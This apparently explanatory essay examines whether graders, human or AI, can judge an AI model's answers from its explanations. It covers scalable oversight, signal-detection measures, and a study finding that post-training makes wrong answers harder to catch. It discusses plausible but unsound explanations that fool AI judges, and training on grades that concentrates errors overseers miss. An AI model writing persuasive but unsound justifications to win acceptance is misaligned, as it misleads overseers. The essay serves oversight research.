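# When the quality of an AI's explanation predicts whether its answer is correct

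## Why overseers grade explanations

When an AI model answers a difficult question, it usually also writes an explanation that supports the answer, either before or after giving it. The people and AI systems that oversee models often cannot check the answer directly. They grade the explanation instead and treat a good grade as a sign that the answer is right, though this sign is reliable on some tasks and misleading on others.

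In February 2026, for example, a group of mathematicians set AI systems ten problems they had solved without publishing the solutions, a challenge they named First Proof. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and posted its proofs. It had asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs to make them easier for readers to verify. OpenAI reported in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it at first thought the proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but concluded it was wrong after reading First Proof's official commentary and further analysis from other mathematicians. In trials the organisers had run themselves, models wrote a confident proof for every problem and got two of the ten right, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*.

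Models have become much better at such problems since then. In October, First Proof (2026) reported that the best system had solved nine of ten new problems, but determining this still took thirty expert reviewers and a two-day meeting.

### Overseers and the answers they cannot check

An overseer is a person or AI system that decides whether to accept a model's output. A grader is an overseer who reads an answer or explanation and gives a verdict on it; published studies also call graders raters, judges or monitors. The referees at First Proof were graders, and so is an engineer who reviews a model's code before merging it. Many graders are now AI models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes an early example, the 2022 method *Constitutional AI*, in which developers write down principles and AI feedback based on them partly replaces continuous human judgement.

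The plainest reason graders leave answers unchecked is that checking is expensive. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes recruiting thirty referees for thirty-nine solutions in First Proof's second round, in June 2026. No solution was longer than twelve pages, and two or three referees read each one. Producing solutions is far cheaper. In the October round, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on all ten problems cost $36.

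Expertise is scarce too. A proof in a specialised field may have only a few dozen competent readers, and an AI agent can work in several fields at once. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent may also act faster than anyone can review what it does.

Overseers sometimes have no answer key because nobody knows the answer, as with open mathematical problems. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on.

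Mathematics has a way around the problem. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, but they don't have to judge the prose. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes the extreme case, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which mathematicians certified before a complete human-readable version existed. It adds that the public takes checking correctness to be the main purpose of peer review, but correctness is what human referees are least able to guarantee for long proofs.

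Few questions outside mathematics and programming come with a checker of this kind. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) separate crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree on it, from fuzzy tasks, where the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may differ. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. One of their examples is deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a new AI system is safe to deploy. An overseer of that work has little to judge it by except the argument for the conclusion.

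Research on this difficulty is called scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the problem of making effective use of limited human oversight when training models, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In several of the proposed methods, an overseer grades explanations. In debate, for example, AI systems argue for and against a claim, and a human judge assesses their arguments rather than the underlying task. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. Grading explanations is much older and more common than these protocols, though, since anyone who accepts an answer because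 the reasoning looked right has done it informally.

### Four kinds of text

The word "explanation" covers texts produced in different ways. A chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it gives its answer. Many providers show users only a summary of it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, warn that a summary may leave out the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a grader would need to judge how secure the answer is, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Summaries are not always labelled as such. OpenAI released what it called "reasoning traces" with ten of its October proofs, but Leech and colleagues found that these were compressed summaries of the model's attempts.

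A post-hoc justification is an explanation that a model writes after it has fixed its answer. The reasons may be excellent, but they came too late to influence the answer. Some texts are hard to classify. Willison (2026) describes a document that OpenAI released in August with ten earlier mathematical results, in which a model "reconstructs how the proof came together" from reasoning that the company did not publish. The reconstruction is both a summary of the original reasoning and an account written after the fact.

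Finally, a model may state a method for solving problems of a given type, with little or none of the working. Execution is carrying out that method on the particular problem. A reader can agree with every sentence of the stated method and still not know whether the model made an arithmetic mistake.

A mathematical proof is unusual because the reader asked for the argument itself. A diagnosis, a forecast or a number is separate from its explanation, so one can be good while the other is bad.

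### Grading the outcome or the reasoning

An outcome grade depends only on the final answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which treats grades as rewards in training, defines the outcome reward as 1 if a verifier finds the answer correct and 0 otherwise. A reasoning grade depends on the steps. Its counterpart in training is the process reward, which scores each step and adds the scores: R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ. Outcome rewards are easy to collect wherever a verifier exists, but they give no information about which step caused a failure. Process rewards give that information, but they are harder to collect, and a model can more easily exploit them if their designers specify them badly.

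Some evaluations grade the answer and the explanation separately. *RetroChessBench* (2026) is a set of puzzles in which a model must reconstruct how a chess position arose and prove its account. It reports whether the answer is correct separately from the status of the proof. A model can earn partial credit for sound deductions even if its final answer is wrong, and a correct answer can receive less than full marks if the proof is incomplete.

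Reasoning grades also depend on how strict the grading standard is. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes two policies for grading mathematics. Under the stricter policy, used for olympiad solutions, omitting an argument that the result needs is a substantial error even if the final answer is correct. Under the policy for research-level solutions, graders accept an expert's sketch and count a similar gap as minor, provided that the solution states the needed claim and gives a coherent route to it, and nobody has found a reason the route fails. The same solution could pass under one policy and fail under the other, so a good grade for reasoning means little to a reader who doesn't know which standard was used.

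### Sound, plausible and faithful

People who call an explanation good may mean that it is sound, plausible, or faithful. Its reasoning is sound if every step is true or follows from what came before. An explanation is plausible if it reads as coherent support for its answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) treats plausibility as relative to an audience, so an explanation is plausible if it seems logical to its readers, whether or not it is correct. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that researchers also use "faithful" for output that sticks to the user's input.

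A small problem shows how the three differ. A shop raises the price of a $200 coat by 20%, then lowers it by 20%. What does the coat cost now? The right answer is $192. Here are four explanations a model might give, each with a hypothetical account of how the model got its answer.

| Explanation | How the model got its answer | Sound | Plausible | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The rise brings the price to $240. A fifth of $240 is $48, which leaves $192." | It copied $192 from a note in the user's message | Yes | Yes | No |
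| "The rise and the cut are the same size, so they cancel, which leaves $200." | It cancelled the percentages | No | Yes | Yes |
| "(1 + 0.2)(1 − 0.2) = 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and 0.96 × 200 = 192." | It did this calculation | Yes | Not to a reader without algebra | Yes |
| "The note in the message has $192, so the answer is $192." | It copied the note | No | No | Yes |

A grader sees only the left-hand column. The first explanation deserves full marks as reasoning, but the grader can't tell from it whether the model can work out percentages. The last explanation describes a bad procedure the most openly and would probably get the lowest grade, even though its answer is right.

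Plausible but unsound explanations are harder to spot on real tasks than in the coat problem. Li and colleagues describe a model that reviewed a piece of C code for security flaws. The code measures a string, sets aside room for two copies of it, and then copies it in twice. The model argued that null characters inside the string would make the measurement too short, so the copies would overflow the space. This is wrong because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character, so the copies fit. The analysis still sounds like a genuine bug report, and a panel of AI judges accepted it unanimously, though two human experts rejected it. *SnapJudge* (2026) includes an AI grader for proofs, and its prompt tells the grader to check each inference "rather than reading for plausibility", evidently to guard against this danger.

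### The case in five premises

If an explanation is a complete derivation of the answer, a grader can confirm the answer by checking every line, because true premises and valid steps cannot lead to a false conclusion. But most explanations name a method, skip steps or summarise, and the grader checks some of what remains. An overseer then needs further assumptions to conclude from a good grade that the answer is probably right.

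Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, point out that users of explanations tend to assume, without saying so, that a human auditor will catch a model's mistakes more easily by reading the explanation than by inspecting the answer alone. The fuller argument below is a reconstruction of what the practice seems to require, and no single advocate has defended it in this form.

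1. A system that can state the right method can carry it out. Suppose that a model writes "apply each percentage to the price at the time" and answers $190. The method is right and the answer is wrong. If that combination is common, a grader who rewards good methods will accept many wrong answers. The relevant evidence comes from studies that compare stating with doing on the same problems, in human learners and in language models.

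2. Good reasoning and right answers go together. This is a claim about frequencies, and it has to hold in both directions: good reasoning should seldom accompany a wrong answer, and bad reasoning should seldom accompany a right one. If right answers often come with bad reasoning, a strict grader will throw away a good deal of correct work. Audits that score the reasoning and the answer separately bear on this premise.

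3. Graders can tell sound reasoning from reasoning that only reads well. Elbakian and Carton give an invented example in which a content-moderation model removes a comment and explains that it contains a swear word used as a personal attack. The explanation gives a reader nothing to object to. A quotation from the comment would, since the writer was only praising a restaurant's barbecue. The evidence here comes from trials in which people or AI systems grade explanations of both right and wrong answers. Such trials must separate skill at telling the two apart from mere readiness to approve, a distinction that signal detection theory makes precise.

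4. The explanation describes what produced the answer. An overseer can sometimes do without this. Elbakian and Carton distinguish asking what an explanation reveals about the model's prediction from asking what the correctness of the explanation reveals about the correctness of the prediction, and for verification they want the second. A complete and sound derivation supports its answer wherever the answer came from. A partial explanation is weaker support: a good method is a reason to trust the number beneath it mainly if the model used that method to get the number. Researchers test this premise by altering a model's input or its written reasoning and watching whether the answer changes accordingly.

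5. All this survives training on the grades. Developers use grades to train models as well as to accept or reject answers, and training favours whatever raises the grade. Better reasoning raises it, and so does an error that the grader fails to notice. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval therefore concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If they are right, a grader who was reliable before training may be unreliable after it, without having become any less careful. The evidence that bears on this comes from training runs in which researchers reward a model for its grades and track, by an independent check, how often its answers are right.

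## How to measure what an explanation tells a grader

A grader's acceptance is evidence that an answer is right only if the grader accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Checking this takes two proportions. The hit rate is the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of an acceptance:

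likelihood ratio = hit rate / false-alarm rate

If the ratio is 1, the grader accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so an overseer learns nothing from an acceptance. If the ratio is 2, an acceptance doubles the odds that the answer is right. The starting odds come from the base rate, the share of the model's answers that are right. With a base rate of 80%, the odds start at 4 to 1, and a ratio of 2 means an acceptance raises them to 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%.

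The likelihood ratio depends on leniency as well as skill. A grader who becomes more lenient will accept more right answers and more wrong ones, and the ratio will usually fall even though the grader is just as good at telling them apart. Signal detection theory separates skill from leniency. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s to study how observers detect a faint signal in noise. In this theory, each answer makes an impression on the grader. Right answers make a stronger impression on average, but some wrong answers make a stronger impression than some right ones. The grader accepts every answer whose impression is above a cutoff.

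Suppose that the impressions of right answers follow a bell curve, and that those of wrong answers follow another with the same spread. Discriminability, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has that proportion of the area to its left. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. A grader who accepts 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones has a d' of about 1 − (−1) = 2, and a grader who is guessing has a d' of 0.

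The criterion, written c, is the position of the cutoff, measured from the midpoint between the two curves:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The value of c is 0 when the grader is as likely to reject a right answer as to accept a wrong one. It is negative when the grader leans towards accepting answers and positive when the grader leans towards rejecting them.

### A thousand answers

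An invented example shows why the distinction matters. A model gives 1,000 answers, 800 of them right. A grader judges the answers first without explanations and then with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 800 | 640 (80%) | 760 (95%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 200 | 80 (40%) | 140 (70%) |
| Verdicts that are correct | 76% | 82% |
| Chance that an accepted answer is right | 89% | 84% |
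| Chance that a rejected answer is wrong | 43% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio of an acceptance | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| d' | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| c | −0.29 | −1.08 |

With explanations, the grader's accuracy rises from 76% to 82% because it is much more willing to accept answers, and four in five are right. Its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by d', barely changes. A researcher who measured only accuracy would miss this and conclude that the explanations helped. Accepting all 1,000 answers without reading them would give 80% accuracy, which is higher than the grader's accuracy without explanations.

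Graders could have achieved almost the same improvement without explanations by accepting more answers. A grader with the original d' who lowered their standard until they accepted 95% of right answers would also accept about 71% of wrong ones. In a thousand answers, that is 142 wrong answers accepted, compared with 140 when graders saw explanations.

With explanations, the grader accepts 120 more right answers and 60 more wrong ones, so the explanations help only if accepting a wrong answer does less than twice the harm of rejecting a right one. That may be true for film recommendations but is unlikely for drug doses, where the overseer would mostly notice that accepted answers had become less trustworthy. Rejections have become more informative, though, because a grader this lenient rejects an answer only when something looks badly wrong.

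The formulas assume that a grader's impressions follow two bell curves of equal spread. If they don't, a change in leniency alone can shift d' a little. A trial also needs enough wrong answers to estimate the false-alarm rate, and these become scarcer as models improve. If a model gets 98 of 100 questions right, the estimate is based on only two answers.

### What the grader knew already

Nearly all of the grader's d' of 1.12 came from the question and the answer. If the researcher had tested the grader only with explanations, that score would have looked like good evidence that the explanations were informative. A grader may already know the relevant fact, solve the problem independently, or notice that a number is implausibly large. A trial therefore needs an answer-only baseline, in which equally able graders judge the same answers without seeing the explanations.

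Graders differ in their baselines and in how much room they have to improve. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) tests answering rather than grading, but its design suits grading too. It compares how well three AI readers answer a question alone with how well they answer it after seeing part or all of another model's reasoning, over 15,030 pairings of a model with a question. Readers that started lower gained more, apparently because they had more mistakes to correct rather than because they got more out of each piece of reasoning. On questions that all three readers got wrong alone, the reasoning led them to the right answer at nearly the same rate, within about 1.7 percentage points.

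Reading the full text of the reasoning, or trace, also led readers to replace some right answers with wrong ones. On the 6,597 pairings where all three readers were right from the question alone, each was still right only about 96% of the time after reading the whole trace. A strong reader has many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to fix, so the same trace can help one reader a lot and another very little.

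Comparing an explanation with no text leaves another ambiguity, because extra text might change a reader's answer whatever it contained. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by adding control texts that match the real reasoning in length, form, or the tokens used (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). It then measures how much more the real reasoning raises the probability that the reader answers correctly than the controls do. Trials of graders could use the same control. If a page of irrelevant but mathematical-looking text raises acceptance as much as a real explanation does, the explanation's content is not responsible for the increase.

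How useful reasoning is to a reader also depends on which model wrote it. *Measuring Reasoning Trace Legibility* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) examined 90,000 traces from 12 reasoning models and measured how useful each model's traces were to weaker readers. The best-performing models' traces ranked among the least useful. Shortening the reasoning for human readers doesn't necessarily help either. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 559 people and found that summaries of the reasoning raised their trust but left their performance the same as with the answer alone.

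### Hard questions and bad explanations

A grader can also appear to read explanations well by noticing which questions are hard. Suppose an easy question has 100 answers, 95 of them right, and a hard question has 100 answers, 45 of them right. Without reading any explanations, a grader accepts every answer to the easy question and rejects every answer to the hard one. The hit rate is 95 out of 140, or 68%, and the false-alarm rate is 5 out of 60, or 8%. That gives a d' of 1.85, far better than the grader in the earlier example. But this grader cannot tell right answers from wrong ones within either question, because all answers to the same question get the same verdict.

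Most of the evidence on this confound comes from automatic predictors of correctness. Researchers usually score these by AUROC, the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) tests how well difficulty alone predicts correctness, using 192,315 responses by the model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems. Its predictor uses only whether the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded, not the question or the reasoning. For 92% of the problems, there was just one other attempt. The predictor's AUROC was 0.873, about as good as many predictors that use the model's internal activity while it reasons, for which papers report between 0.79 and 0.95.

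The same method, used with a different model, reached 0.917 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, so the effect is not limited to mathematics.

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes the confound. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) does this for several scores of how certain a model was of each token as it wrote. The pooled AUROC is a weighted average of two parts:

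AUROC (pooled) = (N_same × A_same + N_diff × A_diff) / (N_same + N_diff)

A_same is the AUROC for pairs of responses to the same question, A_diff is the AUROC for pairs of responses to different questions, and each N is the number of pairs of that type. For a score called the logit gap, A_same was 0.583 and A_diff was 0.801. If the bell-curve assumption holds, these correspond to a d' of about 0.3 and 1.2. The pooled figure was 0.799, close to A_diff, because on average 99% of the pairs compared responses to different questions. A researcher who saw only the pooled figure could not tell that the score was nearly useless for choosing between two answers to the same question. A_diff was higher than A_same in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and score. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) reports the same sharp drop for predictors that read a model's reasoning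 as it unfolds.

Knowing how hard a question is still helps an overseer decide which of many answers to trust, but the explanation did not supply that information. A fair answer-only baseline controls for much of the effect of difficulty, because the grader sees the question in both conditions. It can miss some, since an explanation's length or false starts may reveal that a question was hard. Knowing the difficulty doesn't help an overseer choose the best of three answers to the same question, so for that purpose only comparisons within a question count.

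### A score that balances right and wrong answers

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, built an answer-only baseline into a single measure of how well explanations help a grader. They use the term error verifiability for the degree to which a model's justification lets a reader judge whether its answer is correct, and they measure it with a score named v_bal. Graders give one verdict from the question and answer, and another with the justification added. The first verdict sorts the answers into four cells: wrong answers that the grader accepted (false positives, FP), wrong answers that the grader rejected (true negatives, TN), right answers that the grader rejected (false negatives, FN) and right answers that the grader accepted (true positives, TP). The score for each cell is the share of correct verdicts once the grader has the justification, and v_bal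 is the plain average:

v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

Applying this to the thousand answers takes one more assumption, about which verdicts changed. These numbers fit the totals given earlier.

| Answer | Verdict without explanation | Answers | Correct verdicts with explanation | Cell score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accept (FP) | 80 | 6 | 0.075 |
| Wrong | Reject (TN) | 120 | 54 | 0.45 |
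| Right | Reject (FN) | 160 | 136 | 0.85 |
| Right | Accept (TP) | 640 | 624 | 0.975 |

The average, v_bal, is 0.59. This is lower than the grader's 82% accuracy because v_bal gives the 200 wrong answers as much weight as the 800 right ones, and the explanations led the grader to accept more than half of the wrong answers it had first rejected. A grader that accepts everything scores 0.5. So does a grader that ignores the explanation and repeats its first verdict, because it gets two cells entirely right and two entirely wrong.

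However, leniency can lower v_bal even when d' stays the same. A grader can also score above 0.5 without any help from the justification. For example, a grader who ignores the justifications, judges each answer independently and is right 70% of the time in every cell has a v_bal of 0.7. The score is therefore safer for comparing two justifications of the same answer than for measuring how much a single justification contributed.

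### Nineteen students and three AI graders

Zhu and colleagues tested people and AI graders on the same set of model responses to 40 medium-difficulty, competition-style mathematics problems from the MATH500 benchmark. Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and English reading each judged eight answers without justifications and eight with them, and no student saw the same item twice. Three small AI models, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, judged all 40, both directly and after up to 256 tokens of their own reasoning. The table gives the share of correct verdicts.

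| Graders | Answer only | With justification |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.836 | 0.809 |
| AI, direct verdict | 0.550 | 0.848 |
| AI, after reasoning | 0.850 | 0.908 |

The students did slightly worse with justifications. Nineteen students each judged eight items in each condition, and 123 of their 152 verdicts were correct with justifications, compared with 127 of 152 without. A difference of four verdicts is far too small to show that justifications do harm, but the result does suggest that they were no great help to people who could already work through the problem.

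Much of the direct AI graders' large apparent gain comes from how the researchers chose the problems. Zhu and colleagues used direct answer-only verdicts by AI graders to pick ten items for each of the four cells. Such a verdict had therefore been wrong on half of the items, so an answer-only accuracy near 0.5 was almost guaranteed. When the AI graders could reason in both conditions, their accuracy rose from 0.850 to 0.908, a gain of about seven verdicts out of 120.

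Zhu and colleagues wanted AI graders that behaved like the students for the rest of their experiments. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Without justifications, the AI graders' direct verdicts, given without reasoning first, hardly agreed with the students' (0.065), while verdicts after reasoning agreed moderately (0.481). With justifications, direct verdicts agreed slightly better (0.501) than verdicts after reasoning (0.488). So they let the AI graders reason when they saw only the answer and made them answer directly when they also saw a justification.

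That choice makes the later results harder to interpret, because the graders gain a justification and lose the chance to think at the same time. On the 40 problems, the two changes cancelled out almost exactly (0.850 against 0.848). Zhu and colleagues defend the arrangement as a way to separate the justification's effect from that of extra reasoning, but holding the reasoning effort constant would be a cleaner test. When a grader abandons a correct rejection after reading a justification, the justification may have persuaded it, or the grader may have had no room to redo the calculation. Comparisons between models are less affected, because the same arrangement applies to each model.

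### Better models, less checkable mistakes

Zhu and colleagues then asked whether justifications become easier to check as models improve. They followed two small open models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, through post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning on example responses. It continues with preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of responses with one marked as better, and ends with the released model. Accuracy rose steeply, but the researchers conclude that verifiability changed little. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic problems, v_bal peaked after fine-tuning and fell after preference optimisation.

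Their detailed results support a milder conclusion. For both models on all four benchmarks reported, v_bal was higher at the end of post-training than at the start. Post-training as a whole did make right answers easier to confirm. However, the TN cell got worse in all eight cases. Graders who had correctly rejected a wrong answer were less likely to reject it again after reading the final model's justification than after reading the raw model's.

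Computing d' and c from the GSM8K scores for Tulu separates the graders' skill from their leniency. The conversion is rough because it weights the cells equally and averages over three graders.

| Stage of training | Model accuracy | v_bal | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 32% | 0.737 | 67% | 20% | 1.29 | +0.20 |
| Fine-tuning | 66% | 0.854 | 91% | 21% | 2.19 | −0.27 |
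| Preference optimisation | 82% | 0.823 | 93% | 29% | 2.06 | −0.47 |
| Released model | 88% | 0.839 | 94% | 26% | 2.17 | −0.43 |

Fine-tuning helped the graders a lot. Preference optimisation mostly made them more lenient, with a small loss of discriminability. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it makes every response more fluent, removing the awkwardness that used to reveal wrong answers. Question difficulty is another possible explanation. Preference optimisation cut the share of wrong answers from 34% to 18%, and the questions the model still got wrong were presumably harder, so those errors may have been harder to spot regardless of how the model wrote. Comparing justifications of wrong answers to the same questions before and after training would help decide between these explanations.

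The contrast is starker in the comparison across seven models, which includes the three small open models along with Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4. Those four were leading models in 2025, though the best systems have since overtaken them. On GSM8K, Qwen3 was right 98% of the time and had a v_bal of 0.653, while OLMo2-7B was right 75% of the time and had a v_bal of 0.760. But Qwen3 made so few mistakes that its scores on wrong answers are based on only about one response in fifty. If the answer key is wrong for a few questions, those could be a large part of Qwen3's apparent errors, and the graders who accepted its answers to them would have been right.

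MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, is better for this comparison because every model made plenty of mistakes on it. Grok 4 was right on 72% of the questions and OLMo2-7B on 56%. With the cells weighted equally, graders accepted 86% of Grok 4's wrong answers and only 34% of OLMo2-7B's. This gives a d' of about 0.5 for Grok 4 and 0.8 for OLMo2-7B, and a c of −1.3 for Grok 4 and roughly 0 for OLMo2-7B. Graders were somewhat worse at telling Grok 4's right answers from its wrong ones, and much more inclined to accept its answers whether they were right or wrong.

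Zhu and colleagues say that accuracy and v_bal consistently move in opposite directions across all five of their benchmarks, but there are exceptions. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest v_bal of any model on MATH500, 0.833, and got 90% of the problems right. Qwen3 narrowly led on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A strong model can evidently make mistakes that graders catch. Still, the results show that better answers don't automatically come with explanations that are easier to check.

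### Rewriting the explanation

If justifications are hard to check because of how models write them, rewriting them should help. Zhu and colleagues kept each answer fixed and had a model rewrite its justification in three ways: as numbered steps, in precise professional prose, and in a simplified version without repetition. On GSM8K, all three rewrites lowered v_bal for all three small models, by up to 0.080. The effects on the other benchmarks were small and mixed.

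They also ranked responses by three measures of the model's confidence, including its stated confidence, and rewrote the least confident share to express doubt. If those measures could identify the mistakes, hedging only some of the responses should have worked best. Usually the best result came from hedging every response or none, and the improvement was typically below 0.02. The confidence measures therefore did not identify the wrong answers well enough for hedging to alert a reader to them.

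*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a plausible reason why rewording an explanation reveals so little about whether the answer is correct. In 67.1% of the 1,068 cases it examines, all of them mathematics problems that a model failed at the first attempt, every equation in the reasoning was true. One response multiplied 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, which the problem gave no reason to do, and made no mistakes after that. An automatic detector looking for signs of error within the reasoning did not flag it. Numbering the steps or tidying the prose would still leave a correct calculation of the wrong quantity. A careful person might well catch the mistake by comparing the reasoning with the question, but the question is information from outside the reasoning.

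The two repairs that worked for Zhu and colleagues both add outside information. In reflect-and-rephrase, a model compares the response with several alternative responses to the same question, notes where they disagree, and rewrites the justification to make the doubtful steps visible. This raised v_bal by 0.024 to 0.083 for all three models on both mathematics benchmarks. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH500, the graders caught about 11 percentage points more of the answers in each of the two wrong-answer cells. But they also accepted 5 points fewer of the right answers they had first rejected and 2 points fewer of those they had first accepted. The rough d' rose from 1.45 to 1.70, so the graders had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones as well as stricter.

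Reflect-and-rephrase did not work reliably on factual questions, and on TruthfulQA it lowered Tulu's score by 0.069. Disagreement between attempts can reveal a calculation error, but it is less useful for judging whether a historical claim is true. For factual questions the researchers used oracle-rephrase instead. A model splits the justification into separate claims, a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) checks each one, and the rewritten text has a visible note beside every claim the checker found false or could not verify. Oracle-rephrase improved the score by between 0.026 and 0.086 across the three models and two factual benchmarks.

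Those gains are modest for a method that writes a stronger model's objections into the text. An overseer with a trustworthy fact-checker could instead consult it directly, and one with several independent attempts at a problem could count how many agree. Rewriting the justification is most useful when a person has to make the final decision and needs to see what is in doubt.

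## Stating a method and carrying it out in human learners

The first premise of the case for grading explanations is that a system able to state the right method can also carry it out. Teachers who give marks for a well-explained method assume the same of their pupils. Psychologists and education researchers have studied this assumption for decades, mostly in school mathematics.

### Concepts and procedures

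Researchers usually divide mathematical knowledge into two kinds, conceptual and procedural. *Conceptual and Procedural Knowledge of Mathematics* (Rittle-Johnson and Alibali, 1999) defines conceptual knowledge as a grasp of a subject's principles and of how its ideas are connected, whether or not the person can put it into words. It defines procedural knowledge as sequences of actions for solving problems, and treats the two kinds as ends of a continuum.

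Their test problems looked like this:

3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __

The missing number is 9. A child with the relevant concept knows that the two sides of an equation must be equal, while a child with a relevant procedure knows steps that work, such as adding the three numbers on the left and subtracting the 3 on the right. Many ten-year-olds have neither. They take the equal sign as an instruction to work out a total, so they add all four numbers and write 15, or add the first three and write 12.

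A stated method doesn't fit neatly into either category. "Add up the left side and take away 3" is a procedure put into words. A child can recite it without knowing why it works, or follow it without being able to describe it. Understanding may also be hard to put into words. *Defining and measuring conceptual knowledge in mathematics* (Crooks and Alibali, 2014) reviewed 85 sources that define conceptual knowledge. Of the fourteen that discussed whether people must be able to express it, twelve said that it can also be implicit.

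A child who has the right method still has to carry it out, and can add wrongly. A direct test of the premise would compare the method a child states with that child's answer to the same problem. Researchers in this field often ignore that comparison. Rittle-Johnson and Alibali, for example, gave credit for a correct procedure even if the answer was wrong, because children sometimes made arithmetic errors.

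Matthews and Rittle-Johnson (2009), in *In pursuit of knowledge*, scored similar problems in the same way but also counted arithmetic mistakes. Children used a correct procedure but made an arithmetic mistake on only 3% of test items. They used a correct procedure on roughly 60% of items, so about one correct procedure in twenty led to a wrong answer. The true rate may be somewhat higher, since the researchers often had to infer the procedure from the answer, which is difficult when the answer is wrong. Still, the premise that a child who uses the right method nearly always gets the right answer holds up well for sums this small.

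### What each kind of lesson teaches

Rittle-Johnson and Alibali tested whether teaching conceptual knowledge produces procedural knowledge, and vice versa. They gave 86 fourth and fifth graders two screening problems, and 59 got both wrong. They randomly assigned those 59 to a lesson on the concept, a lesson on a procedure, or no lesson. Eleven then solved a pretest problem without help and were excluded from the comparison, which left 48.

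The concept lesson explained that the amount before the equal sign must equal the amount after it, and gave no method for finding the answer. The procedure lesson taught a method called grouping, in which the children add the other two numbers because there is a 3 on each side. The children then solved more problems of the same form. The next day they tried transfer problems, which moved the blank, replaced addition with multiplication, or had no number that appeared on both sides.

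| | Concept lesson | Procedure lesson | No lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 17 | 15 | 16 |
| Used a correct procedure on problems of the same form | 82% | 93% | Not tested |
| Transfer problems solved, of 10 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Improved on questions about the concept | 76% | 53% | 38% |

Most children who heard only the principle worked out a correct method, which supports the idea that understanding a principle leads to using a correct method. The children who learned grouping did at least as well on problems of the same form, but most went back to wrong methods when the problem changed. On every transfer problem, 13% of them tried a correct procedure, compared with 59% of the children who heard only the principle. The average for children without a lesson is misleading, because four of them solved all ten transfer problems and the others solved almost none.

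The procedure lesson did little to improve understanding. Children in all groups rated procedures that other pupils had supposedly used. Those who had learned grouping became better at telling good procedures from bad ones, almost entirely because they now approved of grouping. Without that rating, their average score fell by 0.26 on a scale from −2 to +2, while the concept group's rose by 0.54.

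Procedural teaching doesn't have to be this narrow. Matthews and Rittle-Johnson compared similar lessons with 40 children, but added six practice problems with feedback and asked the children to explain why answers were right or wrong. Children taught the procedure did about as well as those taught the concept on both familiar and changed problems, though the concept group still understood the equal sign better.

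### Explaining without doing

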